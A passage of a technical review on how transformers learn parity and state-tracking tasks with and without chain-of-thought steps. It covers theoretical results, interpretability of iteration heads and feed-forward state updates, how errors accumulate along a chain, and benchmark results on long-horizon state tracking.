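The version trained only on final answers also generated a chain of k − 1 values before answering. Extra positions for intermediate results, without labels for those results, were therefore not enough to make parity learnable.

### One hidden bit at a time

*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studies a chain closer to the one an iteration head produces. Each step adds one bit from the secret subset to the running parity. If the secret subset is positions {1, 3, 4}, the input 1 0 1 1 0 gives the states 1, 0 and 1. Each state depends on only two earlier tokens, the previous state and the next bit in the subset.

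The next state always equals the secret bit when the last state is 0, and is always its opposite when the last state is 1. Every other input bit agrees with the next state only half the time. Given the last state, a simple correlation therefore identifies the position the network should read. When the only label is the final answer, no single input bit correlates with it if there are at least two secret bits.

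Wen and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer transformer learns this chain in a constant number of updates, with a number of examples that grows almost linearly with N. The feed-forward layer first learns the correlation between the secret bit and the next state. This creates a gradient that moves attention towards the secret bit's position, and the attention weights there come within 1/N⁸ of 1. The feed-forward layer then learns to combine the retrieved bit with the previous state.

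The result is the second lookup of an iteration head. The first lookup is unnecessary because N is fixed, so one layer is enough. Unlike Kim and Suzuki, Wen and colleagues also train the part of the feed-forward layer that computes the successor function. But their proof fixes the embeddings and output weights, and it starts with uniform attention that has no influence on the output.

Wen and colleagues' theorem on training without steps covers transformers whose weights and training process together use much less than Nk bits of memory, and which go through the data only a constant number of times. The memory limit rules out Gaussian elimination, which has to store about N equations with N coefficients each, or N² bits. Under these limits, a transformer needs a number of examples exponential in k to do better than chance, even though a one-layer transformer of this size can represent the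 solution. This separates learning from representation more cleanly than a comparison in which the network without steps could not compute the task at all.

The combined results hold only when k is between N/(log N)⁵ and N/(log N)⁴, with a small correction for the allowed probability of failure. For a million bits and a failure probability of 5 per cent, the upper limit is about 12 secret bits if the logarithms are natural. For 30 bits, the range contains no whole number. The theorems therefore apply to very long inputs, and the evidence for practical lengths comes from experiments.

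In those experiments, Wen and colleagues trained standard transformers with one to four layers and one to four heads on 30-bit inputs, using new examples at every update. Without intermediate steps, the number of examples needed rose exponentially as k went from 1 to 4. On 100-bit inputs, a one-layer network trained without steps failed to learn within the limit of ten million examples once k reached 4. With steps, the same network succeeded for k from 20 to 100, and the number of examples needed grew roughly in proportion to k.

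The lower bound does not cover repeated passes over the same data, which turned out to matter. On 20-bit inputs with six secret bits, most networks learned the task from answers alone when they saw the same 10,000 strings 1,000 times. These strings were about 1 per cent of all possible inputs, so the networks had not memorised every answer. Training with steps took five passes. A four-layer network also succeeded without steps on 50,000 repeated strings but failed on a million. Accidental correlations in the smaller set may have helped it start learning, although Wen and colleagues do not test this explanation.

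In the successful runs without intermediate steps, attention gradually concentrated on a few positions while the loss stayed level, and then accuracy jumped. Wen and colleagues conclude that sparse attention matters for learning parity with or without steps, and that attention becomes sparse sooner with them.

They looked for the same effect in Qwen2-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, using school mathematics problems. Its attention was more concentrated when the problems came with worked solutions than when they were followed only by the answer. However, they scored each text by its most concentrated position, so longer texts had more chances to score as concentrated. They also compared the model with a version trained further on mathematics, which avoids this problem because both models processed the same texts. The mathematical version had more concentrated attention,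 but it differed from the original in more than its exposure to worked steps.

### Full parity has no hidden subset

The number of candidate subsets falls again once k passes N/2. With 20 bits, there are 184,756 subsets of ten bits, 20 subsets of 19 bits and only one subset of 20. Full parity therefore has only one candidate, so a proof that a learner cannot tell the candidates apart does not apply to it. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) cites a hardness result for standard networks that also excludes full parity. The result requires the smaller of k and N − k to grow with N, and for full parity N − k is zero.

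Full parity is also hard to learn from answers alone because its solutions are sharp, meaning that small changes to the weights ruin them. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) uses sharpness to explain why training on intermediate steps helps. It relies on PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a network's error on new examples using the size of its weights and how much its training loss rises when random noise is added to those weights. A network that has small weights and tolerates noise cannot depend on finely tuned values, so it has less room to fit the training examples by accident.

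Lintilhac and Shaikh build a transformer by hand in which one attention head averages the relevant bits and a feed-forward layer turns the average into a parity. The sharpness of this solution grows at most in proportion to D³, where D is the number of bits in the parity. With a chain of thought, D is 2 at every step, because each state is the parity of the previous state and the next bit. Computing the parity of all N bits in a single pass makes D equal to N, so for 100 bits D³ is a million, compared with 8 for each step of the chain.

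In simplified form, their bounds on the error for N-bit parity are

with steps: 4N · e^(B − A)

single pass: 4 · e^(C − A)

The term A depends on the number of training examples and on how much the loss varies between strings. B combines the sharpness and weight size of the hand-built solution for two bits, and C does the same for N bits. The factor N is there because the chain fails if any of its N steps fails. Lintilhac and Shaikh replace C with N · B, so their single-pass bound grows exponentially with length, while the bound with steps grows linearly. If B stays at 0.1, going from 100 to 1,000 bits multiplies the bound with steps by ten and the single-pass bound by about 10³⁹.

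The paper presents the version with N · B as a further upper limit on the single-pass error. But it also states that the terms in C grow faster than linearly, so C should be larger than N · B on long inputs. The single-pass bound then grows even faster than the version with N · B.

"Linearly" also describes only the factor N. B contains one term that grows with the square of log N and another that depends on N in a more complicated way. For a fixed training set, the bound with steps therefore grows somewhat faster than linearly with length.

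The main assumption is that training finds a network that fits all the training examples and is no sharper than the hand-built one, and whose weights are no larger overall. Lintilhac and Shaikh state this separately because a training method that keeps both sharpness and weight size low could still reduce one by increasing the other. They tested the assumption on functions built from parities of one to five bits. Sharpness and weight size were both about a hundred times lower in the trained networks than in the hand-built ones.

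Five bits was also the largest size at which training converged. The assumption is therefore plausible for the two-bit steps of a chain, but there is no such evidence for computing the parity of a long string in a single pass, where training may not find any network that fits the examples. Both formulas give upper limits on the error, so a poor guarantee for a single pass does not prove that the error is high, and some small transformers did learn 32-bit parity without intermediate steps.

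The guarantees are also loose. For sums of ten two-bit parities on 20-bit strings, the fully proved bound becomes informative only with about two billion training examples. If one of its terms is measured on the hand-built network instead of proved, the bound becomes informative at 8,192 examples. Lintilhac and Shaikh give a good reason to expect intermediate steps to help with full parity, but they do not prove that gradient descent learns the chain of steps.

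### Proofs for longer chains

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, do analyse gradient descent, and they prove that a network trained on very short chains can continue to much longer ones. Their input names every state. In this format, the running example becomes

b = flip a, c = keep b, d = flip c, e = flip d, f = keep e

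The model starts from a = 0 and writes b = 1, c = 1, d = 0, e = 1 and f = 1. To find d, it needs the current value c = 1 and the instruction that has c on its right-hand side. Attention finds this instruction by the variable name, so the network needs no position encodings and still works if the instructions are reordered. Finding instructions by name also avoids the position subtraction that makes an iteration head depend on the lengths seen in training.

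The transformer has one layer and processes each short equation as a single unit. Training first uses one-step chains, on which the feed-forward layer learns how each instruction changes a state. It then uses two-step chains, on which attention learns to split its weight between the current state and the matching instruction. The feed-forward layer can update the state in the same way at any chain length, but attention must exclude more irrelevant instructions as the chain grows.

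Huang and colleagues prove that very little attention leaks to the wrong equations after this training. The leak is at most about 1/V^c, where V is the vocabulary size and c is a constant between 0 and 1. It grows roughly in proportion to the length of the chain, so the network stays accurate on chains of up to about V^c steps. The theorem does not specify c or the constant factors, but if V = 10,000 and c = 0.5, for example, V^c is 100.

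This theorem applies when exactly one instruction leads from any given state to any other. Parity has this property, since "keep" and "flip" are the only instructions. Huang and colleagues describe parity as the two-state case, but the theorem as stated requires the number of states to grow slowly with the vocabulary, so it does not quite cover parity.

When the instructions are permutations that move a single item among n places, several of them can lead from one state to another. With five places, 24 of the 120 permutations move an item from the first place to the second. The network can therefore sometimes attend to the wrong instruction and still get the right state, so training does less to concentrate its attention. Huang and colleagues prove that in this case their training extends the chain only by a constant factor.

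The frequency of such lucky errors cannot be the whole explanation. A random wrong instruction gives the right state one time in five in the experiments with five places, and one time in six in the contrasting task, addition modulo 6. Yet networks trained on chains of five steps were nearly perfect at 160 steps only on the addition task. According to the proof, the feed-forward layer also learns differently on permutations, where it responds much more strongly to some parts of its input than to others. This makes it harder to keep attention balanced between the state and the instruction.

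Self-training overcomes this limit. The network writes chains twice as long as those it has trained on, trains on its own results, and repeats. Huang and colleagues prove that the network can reach the longest chain the available names allow. Because tracking an item among five or more places is NC1-complete, they describe their result as the first proof that gradient descent can teach a constant-depth transformer a task outside TC0, assuming TC0 and NC1 differ.

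The proof assumes that most of the attention matrix is fixed at zero, that the two kinds of layer are trained separately, and that the network is given the names it needs to find each instruction. It shows that a learned lookup can extend to longer chains, but does not establish whether an iteration head based on positions would too.

### Globality

Abbe and colleagues propose globality as a more general measure of which tasks transformers can learn from scratch. A task's globality is the smallest number of input tokens that provide some information about the answer, given how often each token occurs in the whole input. The amount of information can be small, but it must shrink no faster than an inverse polynomial in the input length.

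A subset parity with k secret bits, where k is at most N/2, has a globality of k. Any k − 1 bits give no information about the answer, and the count of 1s in the whole string does not help. A chain of running parities has a globality of 2, because each parity depends only on the previous one and one input bit.

Their main conjecture is that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than chance exactly when the globality stays constant as the input grows. They prove only part of it, for one task in which the input lists links that form either one large loop or three smaller ones, and the network has to report whether three marked points lie on the same loop. The theorem covers transformers of polynomial size that have random initial weights and position vectors, use no causal mask, and are trained by gradient descent with limited precision or added noise.

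| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Running-parity steps have a globality of 2 | Proved |
| Training fails on the loop task | Proved, under the conditions above |
| Unlabelled intermediate steps do not help on the loop task | Proved, under similar conditions |
| Training succeeds exactly when globality is constant | Conjecture |
| Unlabelled intermediate steps never overcome high globality | Conjecture |

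Full parity has the lowest possible globality because the count of 1s determines the answer, so globality does not explain why full parity is hard. If the main conjecture is true, a sufficiently large transformer without a causal mask can learn full parity from answers well enough to beat chance. London and Kanade's two-layer networks never beat chance when trained only on answers. This does not refute the conjecture, which allows the network to grow with the input, but it shows that low globality does not guarantee learning in a network of a given size.

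A network may also fail on longer chains even when every step has low globality. On another loop task, a network trained by Abbe and colleagues learned every step of a six-step search but failed when the search took twelve steps. Hiding all but the latest state from the network fixed this, and a similar method let networks handle parity inputs longer than those in training.

### What the labels on the steps provide

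In subset parity, the labels on the intermediate steps reveal the secret subset. In the chain for {1, 3, 4}, the first state always equals bit 1. A learner with 20-bit inputs can usually identify this bit from about ten examples, because any given wrong bit has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the label in all ten. Comparing the first two states then reveals bit 3 in the same way. Whoever writes the training chains must already know the subset, so the theorems on subset parity compare a learner that is given the decomposition with one that has to discover it. They do not show that a model could invent useful steps from answers alone.

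Labels on the intermediate steps of full parity help by making each state a separate task with two relevant inputs, the previous state and the current bit. They don't reveal which bits matter, because full parity always uses all of them. The transfer from the polynomial task to parity showed that a network can also reuse some of what it learns from such steps.

A model can learn the intermediate steps from rewards instead of examples. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) also analyses this kind of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own steps. In the simplest case, it writes the parities of k/2 pairs of secret bits and earns a reward for each correct one. The expected reward is proportional to the sum, over these pairs, of the product of the attention weights on the pair's two bits. If attention is uniform over 64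 bits, each product is 1/4,096. If it is split equally between the two correct bits, the product is 1/4. Attention to any other bit adds nothing, so for every step, training can increase the reward by shifting attention to the correct bits.

Teacher forcing also supplies correct earlier states, which the network will not have when it generates a chain on its own. If each step of a 1,000-bit parity has an independent error rate of 0.1 per cent, the whole chain is correct only about 37 per cent of the time. The final answer is correct about 57 per cent of the time, because a second error reverses the effect of the first. A network that appears nearly perfect during teacher-forced training can therefore be little better than chance when it has to generate the whole chain.

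Once training on intermediate steps has taught a network which positions to attend to, the network may no longer need to write the steps. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, a network learned to compute the parity of 16 secret bits out of 30 without written steps. It trained for 2,000 updates on 500 strings each, a total of one million strings, for a problem with about 145 million candidate subsets.

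## Step-by-step computation in deeper and larger models

The evidence for iteration heads comes mostly from two-layer networks with one head per layer. Deeper networks can divide the work among many heads, as the three-layer network of Cabannes and colleagues already did. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) examined a 12-layer GPT-2-type transformer. They found the clearest signs of step-by-step computation in the feed-forward layers and much weaker signs in the attention heads.

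### A comparison of architectures

Zhang and colleagues used the same running-product task and three 60-element groups as He and colleagues: addition modulo 60, A4 × Z5 and A5. They compared a transformer that writes a chain of thought with eight other models of the same depth and dimension. These included two recurrent networks (a simple RNN and an LSTM), two state-space models (S4 and Mamba), an ordinary transformer, and transformers with feedback connections, looped layers or pause tokens. The models without a chain of thought also trained on the correct product at every position, so their labels were at least as detailed.

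The transformer with chain of thought learned all three groups almost perfectly, even on sequences about 100 times as long as its number of layers. The RNN and the LSTM learned them too. The ordinary transformer and the state-space models failed on long sequences in A5. Feedback, loops and pause tokens increased the length at which failure occurred but did not prevent it.

A network could have reached these scores by a shortcut that uses only the input. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by restricting which elements could occur together in training. For A5, each training sequence contained elements of one type, such as permutations that cycle three objects, while test sequences mixed the types. Because each type can generate the whole group, the training chains still covered every state. The transformer with a chain handled the mixed sequences perfectly, while the LSTM did not.

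This suggests that the transformer uses the states it has written, although Zhang and colleagues note that it does not rule out every other shortcut. The comparison with the LSTM is less informative because the transformer received all 60 elements as tokens in its own chain, whereas the LSTM only labelled its inputs and never received its earlier answers as tokens. When the researchers trained an LSTM to write a chain, it failed to learn the task at all.

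### The state update in the feed-forward layers

Zhang and colleagues used activation patching to find the parts of the network that matter. They took pairs of prompts that had the same layout but led to different next states, and copied the output of one feed-forward layer or attention head from one run into the other. At each step, patching had large effects at the first feed-forward layer, at the position of the input item to be processed, and at the last few feed-forward layers, at the latest token. Patching individual attention heads had little effect.

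The last feed-forward layer accounted for 72 per cent of the increase in the correct state's score. Each of its hidden units, or neurons, adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation, and this vector raises the scores of some states more than others. Each next state results from 60 of the 3,600 combinations of input item and previous state. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for neurons that raise one state's score for all 60 combinations that lead to it.

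For each neuron, they multiplied its activity on each combination by how much it raised the score of the resulting state, and took the 60 combinations with the highest products. If at least 12 of these led to the same state, they assigned the neuron to that state.

| Feed-forward layer | Neurons assigned to a state |
|---|---|
| Last | 90.0 per cent |
| Second to last | 79.6 per cent |
| Third to last | 38.7 per cent |

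In the last layer, 15.5 per cent of the neurons matched a state's 60 combinations exactly. The 12-combination threshold is well above the average of one that Zhang and colleagues calculate for a random choice, but the test is more lenient than it seems from that comparison. If a neuron is equally active on all 3,600 combinations and its output favours one state, the products are highest for exactly the 60 combinations that lead to that state. The neuron then passes with a perfect match even though it has detected nothing. The percentages therefore depend on which states the neurons promote as well as on when they are active.

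A second measurement avoids this problem by comparing which neurons were active on different prompts. Prompts that led to the same state activated almost the same neurons, even if their input items and previous states differed, while prompts that led to different states activated almost entirely different neurons. This held at every step, for all three groups, and in a network about six times as large. It is the best evidence for the claim that the network has learned an automaton.

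It also suggests a more compact successor function than a lookup table with 3,600 hidden units, which is more than the 3,072 in a feed-forward layer of the standard small GPT-2. The function can use fewer neurons if each one responds to a whole set of combinations with the same result.

### Do attention heads still fetch the input?

Individual attention heads had a weak effect, which seems to conflict with the iteration-head account, where deleting either lookup reduced accuracy almost to chance. The explanation below is an interpretation, because Zhang and colleagues did not look for an iteration head.

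Changing the first feed-forward layer's output at the input item changes the prediction at the latest token, so attention must carry the item there.

The patching method would miss the first half of an iteration head. Both prompts in a pair have the same layout, so the end-of-input token is in the same place, and a head that copies that token's position produces nearly the same output in both runs. Swapping the two outputs changes almost nothing, even if the head is important.

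The second lookup should be visible, because the fetched items usually differ. If one head did all the fetching, patching its output would give the network the wrong item. But GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. If several heads fetch the same item, patching one leaves the other copies in place, and the prediction barely changes.

Other results in the same paper support this reading. At every step, some heads carried information to the latest token from the input item due to be processed, as an iteration head does in its second lookup. When Zhang and colleagues prevented the latest token from attending to that item, a simple classifier's accuracy at recovering the item from the network's middle and later layers fell from over 90 per cent to almost zero.

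On longer sequences, other heads attended to the marker between the input and the chain. Zhang and colleagues think that the marker's position collects a mixture of all the input items, and that these heads extract the right item from it with help from the direct lookup. An iteration head also attends to this marker, but uses it to locate the end of the input. Shifting the marker's position code without changing the items could help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

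In the 12-layer network, as in the two-layer one, attention therefore fetches an item and feed-forward layers update the state. It is unknown whether the 12-layer network also computes the item's position by subtraction.

### Skipped and corrupted states

Real explanations often skip steps, so Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on chains with some states randomly removed. At the latest token, a classifier could find the next state and the two after it, with later states appearing in deeper layers. When the researchers suppressed the next state, the following one also disappeared, so the network was computing the states in successive layers. It could do up to three updates between written tokens this way.

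Networks trained to write only every k-th product in A5 failed even at k = 2. Random skipping leaves many single steps in the training data, which may provide the guidance that the regularly shortened chains lacked.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the model with wrong states in the chain. Errors in earlier states had almost no effect, but an error in the latest state reduced the accuracy of the next one to 1.7 per cent. A network that follows the rule should behave this way, because in a group, multiplying two different states by the same element always gives two different results. Correctly updating a wrong state therefore gives another wrong state.

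After training on chains with a wrong latest state, the network's accuracy in this test rose to 89.6 per cent. It had learned to ignore the corrupted token and recover the correct state from the vectors at the previous position, where it had computed that state. Blocking attention to that position in the last layer removed the correct next state from the final feed-forward layer. In a network trained without corruption, the same block made little difference.

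This correction works because the network had computed the right state before someone changed the token. It would also help if random sampling picked the wrong token after the network had computed the right state. But if the computation itself goes wrong, the earlier vectors also contain the wrong state, so the network can't use them to correct the error.

### How errors accumulate

Uncorrected errors limit the length of a useful chain. If every step fails independently with probability p, the whole chain of N steps is right with probability (1 − p)^N. The final parity is right whenever the number of errors is even, which has the probability

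(1 + (1 − 2p)^N) / 2

In the earlier example of 1,000 steps with an error rate of 0.1 per cent, 36.8 per cent of chains have no errors, 18.4 per cent have exactly two and 1.5 per cent have exactly four. Almost all the correct final answers come from these chains.

| Error rate per step | Steps | Whole chain right | Final parity right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 100 | 90.5 per cent | 90.9 per cent |
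| 0.1 per cent | 1,000 | 36.8 per cent | 56.8 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 10,000 | 0.005 per cent | 50.0 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 1,000 | 90.5 per cent | 90.9 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 10,000 | 36.8 per cent | 56.8 per cent |

In a group of 60 elements, a second random error restores the correct product only about one time in 59. With a 0.1 per cent chance of error at each step, the final product after 1,000 steps is therefore right about 37 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than the whole chain is. On parity, a second error cancels the first, so final answers make a model look more reliable than its chains are.

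### Longer inputs than in training

Zhang and colleagues measured a much steeper fall in accuracy with length than the slow decline that independent errors would cause. They trained the transformer on sequences of up to 20 elements and removed its position encodings, a change that other researchers had found to help with longer inputs. The last row of this table is calculated by assuming that the error rate per step stays at its level for length 20.

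| Sequence length | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, per cent | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Transformer with a chain, per cent | 99 | 98.3 | 86.8 | 52.7 | 24 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Expected from a constant error rate, per cent | 99 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.5 |

If the error rate had stayed constant, the transformer would have got nearly 99 per cent of the chains right at 25 elements, but it got only 8.8 per cent right. Some part of its method must therefore stop working just beyond the training lengths. The paper's statement that transformers with a chain can learn sequences of "arbitrary length" is true only for lengths included in training.

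The lookup is a likely cause of the failure. The successor function is the same at step 25 as at step 5, but the network has to find an item in a longer input. An LSTM receives each item as it updates its state, so it needs no lookup. In the transformer, the match between active neurons and the correct state got much worse once the chain passed the longest training length, as it would if attention delivered the wrong items. Zhang and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and they could not explain why the match improved again during the last few steps when the input was only slightly too long. They suspect that longer inputs require a different architecture or training method.

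### Circuits in pretrained language models

Researchers trained all of these networks on a single kind of task, but a pretrained language model has many ways to reach an answer. Dutta et al. found several operating at once in Llama-2 7B, a 2023 model. They gave it puzzles about invented creatures, such as "Tumpuses are bright. Lempuses are tumpuses. Max is a lempus", and asked whether Max is bright. The model wrote out the deduction, which they divided into ten subtasks of three kinds: deciding what to consider next, copying a statement, and combining two statements into a new one.

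They found that the same attention heads handled much of the computation in all three kinds, although they had expected a separate circuit for each. Many heads wrote the answer at the same time, with different heads taking it from the worked examples in the prompt, the question or the chain the model had just written. The model relied on its chain more in some subtasks than in others. An iteration head gets the previous state only from the chain, whereas Llama-2 could sometimes take the answer from the question instead.

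Dutta et al. also had to account for backup circuits, which take over when researchers switch off the heads that normally perform a task. This is another reason removing or patching single heads in a large model can have little effect even when attention is essential.

More recent work on counting comes closer to the iteration head. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* scattered up to 20 short records through a long text and asked models to count them. When models had to answer directly, median accuracy on texts of 1,000 tokens fell from 100 per cent for three records to 30 per cent for ten and zero for twenty. When models wrote out their reasoning first, average accuracy rose by 28 to 63 percentage points across 12 comparisons on texts of up to 20,000 tokens.

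The attention patterns changed too. When Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B answered directly, the relevant heads spread their attention over all the records at once, as a head does when it counts the 1s in a string. When the models listed the records one by one, certain heads attended mainly to the next record to be listed. The vectors at the listed items also gave a much clearer indication of the running count of records found. In Qwen, a classifier identified this count from these vectors 98 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent from the vectors at the records in the original text when the model answered directly.

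Fetching the next record at each step resembles what the second layer of an iteration head does, but many heads can take part. The experiments used a group of 128 heads in Qwen and a group of six in Gemma. The records also differ from the surrounding text in content, whereas a 0 or 1 in a bit string can be identified only by its position.

A model can still make errors when it writes out a list. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* estimates accuracy with the same formula it uses for a whole chain of states, but the error rate is now the chance that a retrieval fails, which can rise with the length of the text. With a failure rate of 1 per cent, for example, a model would count 20 records correctly about 82 per cent of the time, and with 5 per cent, about 36 per cent. With five records and written reasoning, Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy fell from 100 per cent at 1,000 tokens to 43.3 per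 cent at 20,000.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes another partial match, a circuit that LLaMA-7B uses to identify the object in a given box without a chain of thought. One group of heads detects the position of the right object. A second group of five heads carries this position to the end of the prompt and writes it into the queries of a third group, which fetches the object. Similarly, the first layer of an iteration head helps set the second layer's query. But the box circuit performs only one lookup and does not move on to the next item.

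Studies of how models track changing information have also found groups of cooperating heads. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) traces four groups in a similar box task, including a late group that attends to the right object and raises its score. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found a small set of heads in Gemma and Llama models that updates which attribute belongs to which entity and then retrieves it. Information about these pairings appeared in both the queries and the keys in Gemma but mainly in the keys in Llama, so models that behave alike can store the same information differently.

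A model that works through a list must also stop at the right point. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) reports that three "countdown heads" in one layer of a language model track how far a sentence is from its requested length. Their combined output is largest just before the sentence should end. An iteration head instead stops when its lookup reaches the end-of-input token.

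Attention maps alone can be misleading. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) sorts heads in Qwen3-8B by the shapes in their attention maps on a logic task. Its "aggregation" heads form a vertical line and its "copy" heads form a diagonal, and the two layers of an iteration head produce the same shapes. But any head that repeatedly attends to one token produces a vertical line, and any head that copies a phrase word by word produces a diagonal. Identifying an iteration head requires showing that the first pattern determines which tokens are attended to in the second.

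Studies limited to attention cannot settle the question either. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves out the feed-forward layers on the grounds that attention routes most of the information. This is reasonable for finding lookups, but the feed-forward layers computed the new state in the networks Zhang and colleagues studied.

None of these studies has identified an iteration head in a production language model. To do so, researchers would have to find both lookups and the state update in one model and show that they work together. Each published circuit contains only some of these parts. All the models named here have public weights, but outside researchers cannot inspect the leading commercial models in this way.

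### How well language models track state

Performance tests cover more systems than circuit studies do, but they reveal less about the mechanism. Kurtulush compared direct answers with written reasoning in three open models on five benchmarks. On four of them, direct answers were limited to 32 or 64 tokens, which left little room for intermediate steps. The table gives percentage accuracy, first for direct answers and then with a chain of thought.

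| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (knowledge in 57 subjects) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

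Written reasoning greatly improved accuracy in mathematics but barely changed it in the two tests of knowledge. The benefit grew with the number of steps. On GSM8K problems with one step, the largest model answered 54.2 per cent correctly without reasoning and 97.9 per cent with it. With seven or more steps, the figures were 7.1 and 92.9 per cent, although only 14 problems were this long. The gap between answers with and without reasoning remained at 60 to 65 percentage points when the names and numbers in the problems changed, so memorised answers do not explain it.

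These results fit the view that a single pass can perform only a limited number of sequential steps. They also fit the simpler view that more computation of any kind helps, since the models wrote far more tokens when they reasoned. Kurtulush acknowledges that the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. A control with the same number of filler tokens would help distinguish them.

The programming results are harder to interpret. Written reasoning lowered the smallest model's score by 28.7 points, the only statistically significant loss in the study. The smallest model also outscored the largest when both answered directly, which is not what one would expect from a limit on sequential computation. The paper's breakdown of the largest model's direct answers by program depth implies an overall score of about 16 per cent on HumanEval, but the main table gives 62.2 per cent. The breakdown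 is therefore not reliable evidence that deeper programs are harder.

School mathematics rarely takes more than eight steps. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a test with up to 64,000 updates. Models read a list of assignments to between 2 and 16 variables and report the final values. The problems come in four levels:

| Level | Typical update | What the model must do |
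|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | Set x to 4, and never change it | Find the value |
| Aperiodic | Set x to 4, later set x to 2 | Find the latest value |
| Soluble | Add 5 to x, modulo a fixed number | Combine all the changes |
| General | Swap x and y | Follow values as they move between variables |

Parity belongs to the soluble level, because each 1 in the string adds 1 modulo 2. A5 belongs to the general level. The benchmark derives all four versions of a problem from the same source, so they have the same number of variables and the same arrangement of assignments. In a typical problem from the two harder levels, changing a value at about 75 per cent of the steps could alter the result, compared with 8 per cent in the two easier levels.

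In the benchmark's first experiments, networks of 275 million weights were trained directly on these problems, with up to 256 assignments and no written intermediate states. Transformers did not fully learn the general level even at the training lengths. On easier levels, transformers with a common type of relative position encoding stayed accurate on inputs up to about ten times as long as in training, while those without position encodings lost accuracy as soon as inputs exceeded the training lengths. Networks with recurrent layers had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on the first three levels at every length tested. They also learned the general level, but did not fully generalize to longer inputs.

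Pretrained models did worse than these specialised networks. Two seven-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, one of them partly recurrent, did well on the easiest level and reached about 90 per cent on the second. On the general level, they did no better at any length than guessing among the five possible answers. Models did much better when the updates appeared as "magic numbers" hidden in a text than when the same updates described cells in a spreadsheet.

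The benchmark also covers four commercial models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. These models had to write the final values instead of choosing among five answers. All four did well on the two easier levels, but on the soluble and general levels their accuracy fell to chance once inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

In the longest solvable problems, an assignment takes about 12 tokens, so inputs of 10,000 to 64,000 tokens contain roughly 800 to 5,000 assignments. A model that made one error in 10,000 updates would complete about 92 per cent of chains with 800 assignments and 61 per cent of chains with 5,000 without a mistake. Chance-level scores therefore suggest that the models made errors much more often, or that they did not work through the updates one by one. The benchmark scores only the final values, so it cannot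 distinguish between these explanations.

A model may fail to use a state even when it has written it correctly. Mozer and colleagues asked a reasoning version of Gemini 3 to think of a number from 1 to 100 and say whether it was higher or lower than each guess. The model chose 42 in its written reasoning, but when the user later guessed 42, it replied "lower".
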